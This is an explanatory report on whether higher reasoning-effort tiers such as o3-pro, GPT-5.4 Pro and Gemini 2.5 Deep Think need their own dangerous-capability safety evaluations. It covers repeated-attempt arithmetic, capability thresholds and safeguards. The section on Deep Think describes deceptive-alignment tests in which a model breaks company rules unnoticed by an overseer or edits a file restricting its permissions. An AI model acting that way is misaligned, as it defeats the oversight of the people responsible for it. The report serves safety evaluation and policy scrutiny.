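# High reasoning-effort tiers and when they need a new safety evaluation

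## What a higher reasoning tier changes

A reasoning tier is a version or setting of an AI model that determines how much computation the model spends on an answer. Developers such as OpenAI and Google sell a standard tier for everyday use and, for more money, a top tier with a name like "Pro" or "Deep Think", which reasons for longer or works through the same problem several times. They also test their new models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that has these abilities. Some of these tests are slow and expensive. After finishing them on the standard tier, a developer must decide whether the top tier needs its own tests, and developers have decided differently from one release to the next.

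The argument for skipping a second round of safety evaluation starts from the model's weights. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes training as adjusting these weights in response to the model's mistakes. Using the trained model is called inference, and the computation used to produce an answer is called inference compute.

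A top tier can run on the same weights as the standard one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 Pro as GPT-5's reasoning model with parallel test-time compute, which means running several lines of reasoning at once and combining them or choosing among them. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may also differ in its weights, since Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists extra training. Where the weights are identical, the developer has already tested the same model, but only through its answers at the standard setting, and those depend on how much computation went into them.

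### Three ways to spend more

A language model writes one token, or word piece, at a time, and computes each from the text before it. A reasoning model writes a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, so each step can build on the earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then explained away the poor fit. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Developers train models to reason like this through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. OpenAI writes that this training teaches its models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

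The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is to let the model reason for longer, and many models have a reasoning-effort setting for this. How much it helps depends heavily on the task. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning chains do not reliably help with questions that depend on factual knowledge. Building on earlier answers can also keep a model from exploring alternatives. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) covered 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark and found that 53.8% of runs became stuck in a limited set of answers within four rounds.

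A developer can also run the model on the same question many times in parallel. The model picks its tokens partly by chance, so the attempts differ and some may succeed where others fail. The developer then needs a way to get a single answer from them, such as a majority vote, a program that checks each answer, or a second model acting as judge. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes parallel attempts, which run independently of one another, from a longer chain, where later computation relies on earlier computation.

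Sampling many answers in parallel is not interchangeable with reasoning, even when both use the same number of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared the two on a task with many successive steps. At each step, it took a majority vote over parallel answers from a non-reasoning Gemma 3 model, using enough answers to match the token count of the model's reasoning counterpart. The vote helped marginally, far less than reasoning did.

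The last option is to let the model run for longer with tools. In an AI agent, software called scaffolding connects a model to tools such as a browser, a command line or a memory, so that the model can act, look at the result and act again. The limit on a run may be a number of hours, a number of steps or a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 on simulated computer networks suggest that run length can matter. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini completed one of the five scenarios unaided in two of 30 trials, while the full-size gpt-5-thinking completed none. OpenAI's likely explanation was that the larger model typically ran for less time.

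However, more time does not always improve results much. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's mean score on a machine-learning task rose from 52.0 to 52.7 when its working time doubled from 6 to 12 hours. That is one task and one fairly small model, and in some hacking tests scores keep rising with the token budget. The benefit of a longer run therefore has to be measured for each task.

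A commercial top tier may mix all of these methods, and buyers often cannot tell in what proportions. OpenAI's *o3-pro* page describes a version of o3 "with more compute", at ten times o3's input price, but does not explain how o3-pro uses that compute.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Parallel attempts are the kind of extra compute whose benefit is easiest to work out on paper. Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p each time it tries. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

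1 − (1 − p)^N.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and checked it on mathematics problems and on attempts to talk models out of their safety rules. The data matched the formula on each problem.

Take p = 0.1 and N = 16. Then 0.9^16 is about 0.185, and the chance of at least one success is about 81%. The gain depends a great deal on where p starts:

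| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

Gains this large occur in practice. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a coding model try to repair a set of real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded on 56% of the faults, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

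But a user of a top tier gets only one of the sixteen answers. To calculate the success rate, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, therefore multiplies the chance that at least one attempt is correct by the chance that the selector picks a correct attempt when there is one. If the second chance is 60%, the success rate in the worked example is 0.81 × 0.60, or about 49%. That is almost five times the rate for a single attempt with the same weights, but still much lower than 81%.

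The 60% can vary for the same selector. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. With p = 0.1, correct answers that pass the checker make up 9% of all attempts, and so do wrong answers that pass, because wrong answers are nine times as common. Half of the accepted answers are therefore wrong, however many attempts the system makes. By Iyengar's formula, the success rate is about 48% after 16 attempts and can never exceed 50%.

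Brown and colleagues found a similar limit on mathematics word problems. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt from 82.9% to 98.44%. When a majority vote or a scoring model chose the final answer, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### Hidden flags and laboratory advice

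How well a selector can perform depends mostly on whether answers can be checked. Answers to hacking exercises are easy to check. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model attacks a practice system to retrieve a secret string, called the flag, and any string it submits can be compared with the correct one. Real attackers have much the same advantage, since they can usually tell whether they have got in.

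Laboratory advice is harder to check. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out 52 procedures they had used themselves, each with three questions that describe a mistake and the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong. OpenAI can mark the replies because it holds the answer key. A scientist in the laboratory has no key, and may have to run an experiment to find out whether a plausible diagnosis is right. A selector inside a top tier has no key either. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that where nothing can verify an answer, the usual fallback is some form of aggregation, such as a majority vote. But a vote needs answers that match, and free-form advice seldom does. Other models can judge the answers, but they are fallible too. Even in mathematics, where answers are definite, Iyengar reports that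 for a third of the wrong answers on one benchmark, at least six of eight AI judges were fooled.

Extra attempts can even make results worse when wrong answers do harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) showed this with programs that passed their tests but contained hidden bugs. The net benefit of further attempts soon shrank and then became negative, because the first few attempts solved the easy problems, and on the hard ones that remained, a program that passed was more likely to have hidden bugs.

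This matters for safety testing because testers already use repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on each of its capture-the-flag challenges 16 times and reported pass@12. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts. A top tier that made 16 attempts and recognised the flag every time would reach 81%. On a task like this, the standard model's pass@12 score already includes most of what parallel attempts would add to a single answer. It doesn't include any gain from a longer chain of reasoning, or from a user sending the top tier a dozen requests.

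On laboratory questions, a score based on one answer per question includes none of the benefit of parallel attempts. A developer could also compute pass@k, but it counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct, as if the user had the answer key. The standard tier's pass@k would therefore overstate what a top tier can deliver if it selects poorly among its attempts, while the standard tier's single-answer score could understate it. The developer would still need to test the top tier itself.

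Even on checkable tasks, the number of attempts limits what a test can detect. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent failed a network-intrusion scenario in all 16 attempts reported at its launch. When OpenAI later gave it 30 attempts for the GPT-5 system card, it succeeded once. An agent with a true success rate of one in 30 has a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the first result was not strong evidence that the agent could not complete the scenario.

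### Where independence fails

The formula needs the value of p for a particular problem, but published scores are averages over many problems. Using the average gives a figure that is too high, sometimes by a long way. If a model solves half the problems in a test 19% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average is 10%, as in the worked example, but after 16 attempts it has solved about 56% of the problems, not 81%. In a real case from Iyengar, a small Llama model solved an average problem in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time, which would imply 96% after ten tries if every problem were equally hard. Calculating from the measured solve rates gives 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helps less than one might hope, since the second model Iyengar examined tended to fail on the same problems.

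Most of the tasks used to judge whether a model is dangerous are probably in this tail of problems it hardly ever solves, because developers choose tasks at the edge of what models can do. Parallel attempts help little with these problems. A longer chain of reasoning, or a longer run with tools, might make some of them solvable, though still difficult, but developers can't calculate whether it does from the standard tier's scores.

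Independence can also fail in a way that improves results. Wang and colleagues let ten agents share a forum where each could read the others' notes. On the machine-learning task mentioned above, the team scored 79.0 on average, against 69.1 for the best of ten agents working alone. On a browser-hacking task scored from 0 to 16, a team of ten averaged 5.40 and a single agent 3.75. A top tier whose lines of reasoning exchange partial results could therefore exceed the formula's estimate, even the estimate for a perfect selector.

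### Thresholds, cards and the question for testers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for its then-upcoming model Astra.

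Google's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level. Google also sets an alert threshold below it, and the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows this threshold to draw on expert assessment as well as test results. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets closer study. The gap is meant to give warning before a model crosses the Critical Capability Level. Developers report the outcome in a system card or model card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards.

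Both companies accept that a score depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. OpenAI's framework calls for tests at the "highest-capability tier of system settings" and treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability. Google commits to seeking "appropriate" inference compute. Neither phrase settles what a developer should do when it has tested one setting and wants to sell another, so for each release it has to judge whether the results still hold.

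Whether the standard tier's result is enough depends partly on how far it falls below the alert threshold. Suppose the threshold is 40%. In the worked example, the standard tier scores 10% and the top tier 49%, so a developer that relied on the standard result would miss the crossing. If the model had solved each task only 1% of the time, sixteen independent attempts with a perfect selector would have raised its score to 15%, and the standard result would have been enough to rule out a crossing from parallel attempts alone.

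## o3-pro and later Pro releases without their own safety tests

OpenAI released o3-pro on 10 June 2025, eight weeks after o3, and published no safety tests of it. In the release note, OpenAI explained that o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 system card for safety details. It later released GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro with system cards that covered only the standard tier. Whether OpenAI's reasoning holds for o3-pro depends on how much more capable o3-pro was than o3 and how far o3 was from OpenAI's thresholds.

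### What o3-pro added to o3

o3-pro cost ten times as much per token as o3, but only because OpenAI had cut o3's price by 80% that day. Willison (2025), a programmer who keeps a running log of model releases, recorded the change. The price of o3 fell from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, while o3-pro came in at $20 and $80. At the previous day's prices the ratio would have been two, so price is a rough guide at best to how much more compute o3-pro used. It was certainly slow. Willison waited 124 seconds for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and some early users reported waits of more than 20 minutes.

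According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI's reviewers preferred o3-pro to o3 in every category tested. In *o3 turns pro*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) calculated that o3-pro's 64% win rate over o3 would put it about 100 points higher on a popular chatbot ranking. He didn't put much weight on this because the two models give very similar answers, so even a slight improvement can win most direct comparisons.

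Outside tests found a smaller gain. The research group Epoch AI gives o3 and o3-pro the same score, 147, on an index that combines many benchmarks. On the eight tests it lists for both models, o3-pro leads on four, trails on three and ties on one. Its largest lead is on questions about long stories, at 97% against 89%, and it trails by two points on each of two sets of abstract puzzles. The benchmark results Mowshowitz collected were also mixed. On LiveBench, o3-pro did no better than o3 overall and much worse on coding tasks that require tools. On a word-grouping puzzle, it scored 87.3% against o3's 79.5%.

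OpenAI described o3-pro's key strength as reliability. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches o3-pro Model Focused on Reliability, Amid Mixed User Feedback* reports that o3-pro beat o3 on OpenAI's "4/4" test, in which a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all four attempts. This test magnifies small improvements. A model that is right 80% of the time on every question would score 41%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 66%. On pass@12, which requires only one success in 12 attempts, both would score almost 100%. A safety test that uses pass@12 could therefore miss the improvement OpenAI was advertising.

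### How close o3 was to High

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) placed o3 below High in all three categories that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

o3 came closest to the High threshold in biology. A model counts as High if it can give a novice real help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of this and that it expected them to cross the line soon. One test had 108 questions about how to fix faulty laboratory procedures. The median PhD scientist scored 42%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 54%. The only version of o3 that beat the median could browse the web and was what OpenAI calls a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer harmful requests instead of refusing them. No version reached 54%. On a multiple-choice test of practical know-how that scientists seldom write down, o3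 beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63% but not the consensus score of 80%.

The margin below the High threshold was small. In August 2025, two months after releasing o3-pro, OpenAI launched o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, and treated it as High in biology.

The margin was wider in cybersecurity. Given 12 attempts at each task, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. It could not get through either of OpenAI's two simulated networks on its own or with a rough plan of attack, and succeeded only when OpenAI also supplied part of the code. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, found that o3 solved none of its four hard challenges. In self-improvement, o3 reproduced 44% of a sample of code changes by OpenAI's staff, but it scored only 18% on a test of replicating research papers from scratch.

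A High rating would have required OpenAI to write a report on its safeguards before release. OpenAI had already added some safeguards, including a monitor that could block answers about biological and chemical weapons. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of 309 unsafe conversations. If it also covered o3-pro, failing to notice that the model had reached the High threshold would have been less dangerous than the lack of tests suggests. However, OpenAI had not shown that these safeguards were enough for a High model.

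### The argument from shared weights

OpenAI's release note gave a conclusion and one reason for it. A fuller version comes from a reader who replied to Mahajan and a co-author (2026), *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post about the later Pro releases on the forum LessWrong. The reader's guess was that OpenAI regards a model as safe to deploy only if it would be safe with any scaffolding around it, including scaffolding built by someone malicious. A Pro tier would then be one more piece of scaffolding. Applied to o3-pro, the argument needs three premises:

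1. o3-pro runs on the same weights as o3.
2. OpenAI's tests of o3 drew out what o3 can do with much more inference compute.
3. A determined user could already build something similar from repeated calls to o3.

There is little reason to doubt that the weights are the same, although the evidence is mostly OpenAI's word. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, wrote the day after the release that the "weights are the same", but as Willison notes, he was talking about the cheaper o3. Sanders also wrote that OpenAI gives a changed model a new name, and the one exception he stated was not o3. So the o3 on sale in June should have been the one that OpenAI tested in April.

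Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI's card was largely not based on tests of the finished o1. For o3, OpenAI did run a final round of automated tests on the versions it was about to launch.

The elicitation premise is harder to assess, because OpenAI tried hard to elicit o3's capabilities in some ways but not in others. It used helpful-only models, which reveal more than customers would normally see. The released o3 refused every question about the operational planning of a biological attack, while the helpful-only version scored above 20% at each of the five stages tested. For hacking challenges, OpenAI also gave o3 12 attempts, so those scores already include most of the gain from parallel tries. The results on the simulated networks also suggest that more attempts would add little, because in the harder network, o3 with hints kept getting stuck at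 the same step, where it had to run its own code on the web server.

The premise is much weaker for biology. OpenAI's descriptions of the biology tests don't give the number of attempts. If o3 answered each question once, the scores include none of the gain from parallel attempts. Reliability also matters more in biology than in hacking. A hacker can keep trying until something works, but a novice who gets four different answers about a failed experiment may not know which to trust. A tier that consistently gave the right answers o3 gives only occasionally would be more useful to that novice, even if it had no more knowledge than o3.

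OpenAI called o3's results a lower bound and said that longer runs and different scaffolding, among other things, could bring out more ability. o3-pro may have provided both. One hint is that, according to OpenAI's model page, o3-pro is available only through a newer API, partly so that the model can go through several turns before it responds.

### Could users build it themselves?

Some users were already running o3 many times on the same task. In May 2025, Willison described how the security researcher Sean Heelan had run o3 100 times on code from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to look for a flaw he already knew about. It found the flaw in eight runs. In another 100 runs with more of the code, it found a previously unknown flaw once. At those rates, a system that makes 16 independent attempts would find the known flaw at least once 74% of the time and the new one 15%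 of the time.

Heelan still had to pick out the real findings, and he estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. Repeated calls are a workable substitute for a top tier here because an expert can check a suspected software flaw against the code. They work less well when the user can't check the answers and needs a good selector to choose among them.

OpenAI may have an advantage in building a selector because its API does not show users a model's raw chain of thought. A selector built by users can compare only the final answers. One built by OpenAI could also use the reasoning behind each answer, which might show that one was tested and another was a guess. The LessWrong reader suggested asking the model to include a summary of its reasoning with each answer, then having a model choose the best. That recovers some of the information, but a summary can leave out a doubt or a skipped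 check. Outsiders do not know whether o3-pro's selector uses the reasoning, or even whether o3-pro has a separate selector. OpenAI could have measured how much this matters before release by comparing o3-pro with a home-made system on the same questions.

Cost did little to stop users from asking o3 the same question many times, since one o3-pro answer cost as much as about ten o3 answers of the same length. Lack of skill is more of an obstacle, and it matters because OpenAI defines High in biology by what a model does for novices. A programmer can easily write a script that sends a question 16 times and judges the replies. Someone without technical training is less likely to think of doing this, and o3-pro made the script unnecessary.

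Even if anyone could rebuild o3-pro from o3, that would show only that releasing o3-pro added little risk beyond what o3 had already created. The risk from o3 itself might still have been unacceptable. If customers can build a stronger system from a model on its first day of sale, the model's tests should include such a system. Under the rebuilding argument, testing at higher compute is therefore still necessary, but it should happen earlier, when the standard tier is released.

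### What Brundage and Mowshowitz objected to

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, criticised the release at the time, in comments that Mowshowitz quotes at length. Brundage pointed out that developers speak of a "system card" because the model is not the only thing that matters. He suspected that o3-pro was at the same Preparedness Framework level as o3, and he would not have been very worried if it were the most capable system OpenAI would ever release. But the habit bothered him, because more launches were coming and he thought that "lax processes/corner-cutting/groupthink" became more dangerous with each day. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would hardly differ and its staff had more urgent work, it should have said so.

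Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI could do without a new card if it explained why, and he listed three possible explanations. The tests of o3 might already have covered the use of more inference compute. OpenAI's staff might have tested o3-pro and found no difference that mattered. Or OpenAI might not count a product for subscribers paying $200 a month as a release, which he thought was a bad reason but consistent with its past decisions. He guessed that OpenAI had tested o3-pro and found nothing serious, but he still wanted to see its scores on the same charts as o3's.

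The argument that o3-pro was available only by subscription would not have applied, because OpenAI also sold it to developers by the token. The claim about higher inference costs is partly true. It fits the hacking challenges, which allowed 12 attempts, but OpenAI has published nothing similar for biology. OpenAI may have run tests it did not publish, and even a few would have helped a lot. o3 was "on the cusp" in biology, the one category where a small gain could have changed the rating, so scores for o3-pro on the existing laboratory questions would have measured its ability instead of leaving it to be inferred.

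### GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

The same complaint returned nine months later. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, with a system card for Thinking alone. In their LessWrong post, Mahajan and the co-author argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, and that nobody had published a safety test of it. They compared it with the leading models from Google and Anthropic:

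| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.3% | 94.4% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), no tools | 44.4% | 42.7% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 51.4% | 58.7% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 77.1% | 83.3% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 85.9% | 89.3% | 84.0% |

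GPT-5.4 Pro led on four of the five rows, though by only a tenth of a point on GPQA Diamond, and the companies did not all use the same tools. From these scores, the post predicted that Pro would also lead on tests of virology and other biological work. That may well have been right, but the table has no column for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the comparison that matters most for the missing card. Without it, the table doesn't show how much of Pro's lead came from the extra compute and how much was already in the model that OpenAI had tested.

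The authors found the issue by accident. During a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, they mistakenly ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. The mistake cost $6,000. Pro scored 78.3% without tools on the part about reading scientific figures, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They called the gain "quite a high uplift" but did not give a score for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so its size is unknown. Reading figures is also quite different from helping a novice make a weapon. They looked for official results to check theirs against and found none for Pro.

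They could not establish whether OpenAI had tested either Pro model privately, but they offered to bet "significant money" that it had not tested GPT-5.4 Pro as thoroughly as the Thinking card describes for that model. They thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's existing filters would block dangerous requests. They worried instead that outsiders would get a false picture of what the best systems could do.

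How much the missing tests mattered depends on which thresholds the standard tier had already reached. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.2 Thinking as High in biology, so a better biology score for GPT-5.2 Pro would not have triggered the High safeguards a second time. In cybersecurity, GPT-5.2 had not reached High, and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says it had no plausible chance of doing so. Its capture-the-flag score again allowed for 12 attempts, but OpenAI counted single attempts on a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, to measure consistency. On that test, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 11 percentage points below gpt-5.1-codex-max, a coding model that can carry its work across several context windows. A Pro score would have been most informative there, because OpenAI had advertised o3-pro for its consistency. It probably would not have changed the rating, because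 OpenAI also required strong results on simulated networks, and GPT-5.2 failed three of the nine scenarios.

By March 2026, fewer risk classifications depended on a separate Pro test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in both biology and cybersecurity, the latter because OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability. Only self-improvement remained below High, and by a wide margin. On 20 problems that had each delayed an OpenAI team for more than a day, no model OpenAI compared scored above 8.33%. The more important open question for GPT-5.4 Pro was whether extra compute brought it any closer to Critical.

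Readers soon told Mahajan and the co-author that the problem was older than they had thought, and pointed them to the criticism of o3-pro. The two added a correction at the top of the post, saying that Pro "models" were probably just scaffolding on top of the Thinking models and that others had raised the issue for o3 and GPT-5. In the discussion, they accepted that "best system" was more accurate than "best model".

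They kept their recommendations. The main one was that a team of one to three people should run a fixed set of public safety tests on every major release that lacks a proper card. One of their reasons was that OpenAI clearly considers Pro more capable, since it charges far more for it and lists it as a separate model. Price is weak evidence of capability, because o3-pro cost ten times as much as o3 and has the same score on Epoch AI's index. Their better reason was that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's judgement about when a Pro tier needs its own tests. With GPT-5, OpenAI called the standard tier's results "strong proxies" for the Pro tier's but still tested Pro on biology, because the standard model was near High. For GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, it published neither Pro results nor an explanation of why it no longer needed them.

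## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and its full evaluation

On 1 August 2025, less than two months after OpenAI released o3-pro without new safety tests, Google released a top tier called Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and published test results for it in every risk domain the company tracked. Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, which the standard tier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had not reached in earlier tests. But Deep Think had received extra training in addition to using more inference compute, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the compute.

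### Why Google tested again

Google announced Deep Think in May 2025 but did not release it right away. In its blog post *Gemini 2.5*, the company said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and advice from safety experts. When Deep Think came out in August, only subscribers to the AI Ultra plan could use it, with a fixed number of prompts a day. The plan cost $249.99 a month, according to VentureBeat's *Google releases Olympiad medal-winning Gemini 2.5 Deep Think AI publicly*.

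In the model card, Google says it ran the full tests because of "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the 2.5 Pro models it had tested before. That matches the safety framework in force at the time, which said that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, intended to test models that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities.

Deep Think scored much higher than 2.5 Pro on all four benchmarks in the card, which compares the models without tools. It scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 21.6% for 2.5 Pro. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, it scored 87.6% against 74.2%, and on an American mathematics contest 99.2% against 88.0%. On the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, it scored 60.7% against 31.6%. The last comparison probably understates the gap, because Deep Think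 had one attempt at each problem while 2.5 Pro produced 32 solutions and picked the one it rated highest.

Google gave no figure for how large a difference must be to count as exceptional, but Deep Think's lead was much clearer than o3-pro's lead over o3, which disappeared on Epoch AI's combined index.

### The CBRN tests

The Critical Capability Level in this domain is CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it if it can significantly help someone with few resources carry out scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses, thereby substantially increasing that person's ability to cause mass casualties.

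Google began with multiple-choice questions from three outside benchmarks, covering virology, laboratory biology, and biological and chemical knowledge related to weapons. The reasoning is that an attacker would need this kind of knowledge and much more, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score is only weak evidence of danger. Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark. Google averaged the results over 100 runs with the answer choices shuffled, so the scores measure how often a single answer is right and fully reflect any gain in reliability.

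Specialists then judged the model's written answers to open-ended questions in biology and in the radiological and nuclear domains. A layperson might ask some of these questions, while others would challenge someone with a PhD and years of experience. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed, and sometimes more accurate, than those earlier models gave to the same prompts. It did not consistently get a user through all the hardest steps.

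For Deep Think, Google also had eight internal and seven external experts examine the model more closely. They worked through specific scenarios as an attacker with few resources, then estimated how much the model would raise the chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely such an attack was to succeed without the model, but judged that in some parts of the process the model helped substantially more than web searches. Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly because of this exercise and the model's general capabilities.

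Independent groups also tested the model. Their interim results showed better planning and some answers that a user could act on, but answers varied between attempts and contained mistakes that only an expert would notice. A novice would have trouble with both problems, so the extra compute had not yet given Deep Think the consistency that would make it most dangerous.

Google left open whether Deep Think had reached the Critical Capability Level itself. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5*, the technical report on the standard models, Google sets the lower alert threshold so that a model that stays under it is unlikely to have a successor that reaches the Critical Capability Level before the next regular tests. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* blurred the two thresholds. It said the alert threshold meant that the model could significantly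 aid people developing weapons of mass destruction, which is closer to the definition of the Critical Capability Level.

The verdicts on 2.5 Pro and Deep Think are also hard to compare because Google changed the tests as well as the model. Its internal CBRN tests of 2.5 Pro consisted of the multiple-choice and open-ended questions. For Deep Think, Google added an exercise with 15 experts, which was the main reason the model was judged to be at the threshold. Deep Think did score higher on the questions both models answered, but 2.5 Pro might also have looked more dangerous if the experts had examined it in the same way.

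### Hacking, AI research and deception

In the other domains, Google could mostly compare Deep Think with 2.5 Pro on the same tests:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, easy | 74 of 76 | 73 of 76 |
| Hacking challenges, medium | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Hacking challenges, hard | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Situational awareness | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Stealth | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4, with a fifth assumed solved |

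The hacking challenges are capture-the-flag exercises. Google aims the easy ones at college students, the medium ones at graduate students and the hard ones at experienced security professionals. Deep Think had 10 attempts at each easy or hard challenge and 20 at each medium one, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

A second hacking test covers skills that real attackers need, such as reconnaissance and staying hidden. Deep Think solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, with up to 50 attempts at each. 2.5 Pro's published score on the hard set is higher, at 6 of 12, but Google made a few challenges more realistic, and therefore harder, before testing Deep Think. Google reports that Deep Think does better than 2.5 Pro on the revised set.

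Google concluded that Deep Think had not reached either of its Critical Capability Levels for cyberattacks. One requires a model to drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example by automating them. The other requires a cut of about a factor of ten in the cost of high-impact attacks. 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for the second level, so Deep Think's results did not change that finding.

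To test whether the model could speed up AI development, Google used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that take a skilled person several hours. It left out two that need internet access. Each task is scored on a scale where 0 matches a poor starting solution and 1 matches a good solution written by a human. Deep Think averaged 0.96. This was below the alert threshold, which Google DeepMind had set above human performance because the tasks are short and self-contained compared with real research. Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro on some tasks and worse on others, and Google rated the two as broadly similar.

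The last domain Google evaluated was deceptive alignment, the risk that a model works against its overseers while appearing to cooperate. The stealth challenges give the model a devious goal that it must reach without raising suspicion. In one, the model handles customer-support requests and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules, as long as an overseer does not catch it. The situational-awareness challenges test whether the model can work out facts about its setup and use them, such as by editing a file that restricts what it may do.

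Deep Think solved one stealth challenge, and its total also counts one that Google skipped because earlier models had already solved it. That total equals 2.5 Pro's, but the two models may not have had the same number of attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares several models on these tests and notes that all of them had 50 attempts except Deep Think.

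### The safeguards and the safety case

Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN level, so it added safeguards before launch. It ran the capability tests without these safeguards, so the results describe what the model could do for someone who bypassed them all.

Some safeguards act on the model and the surrounding system to prevent dangerous answers. After the model has answered, an automated process reviews usage and flags possible misuse, then people, including CBRN specialists, look at the flagged conversations and can have an account disabled. This review cannot stop the first harmful answer, but Google argues that building a weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, which gives reviewers many chances to notice. Limits on how often a subscriber can use Deep Think slow an attacker further.

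Google then wrote a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google based it on the safeguards and the results of specialists' attempts to break them. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that also makes release decisions, reviewed the case before launch.

Outsiders can't assess the safety case in the same way. The card lists the safeguards and the conclusion that they address the risks Google had identified, but it doesn't include how often the specialists got past the safeguards. OpenAI had been more specific about one safeguard for o3, publishing the number of unsafe conversations its monitor missed. The people who judged Google's safety case also worked for Google, which wanted to sell the model.

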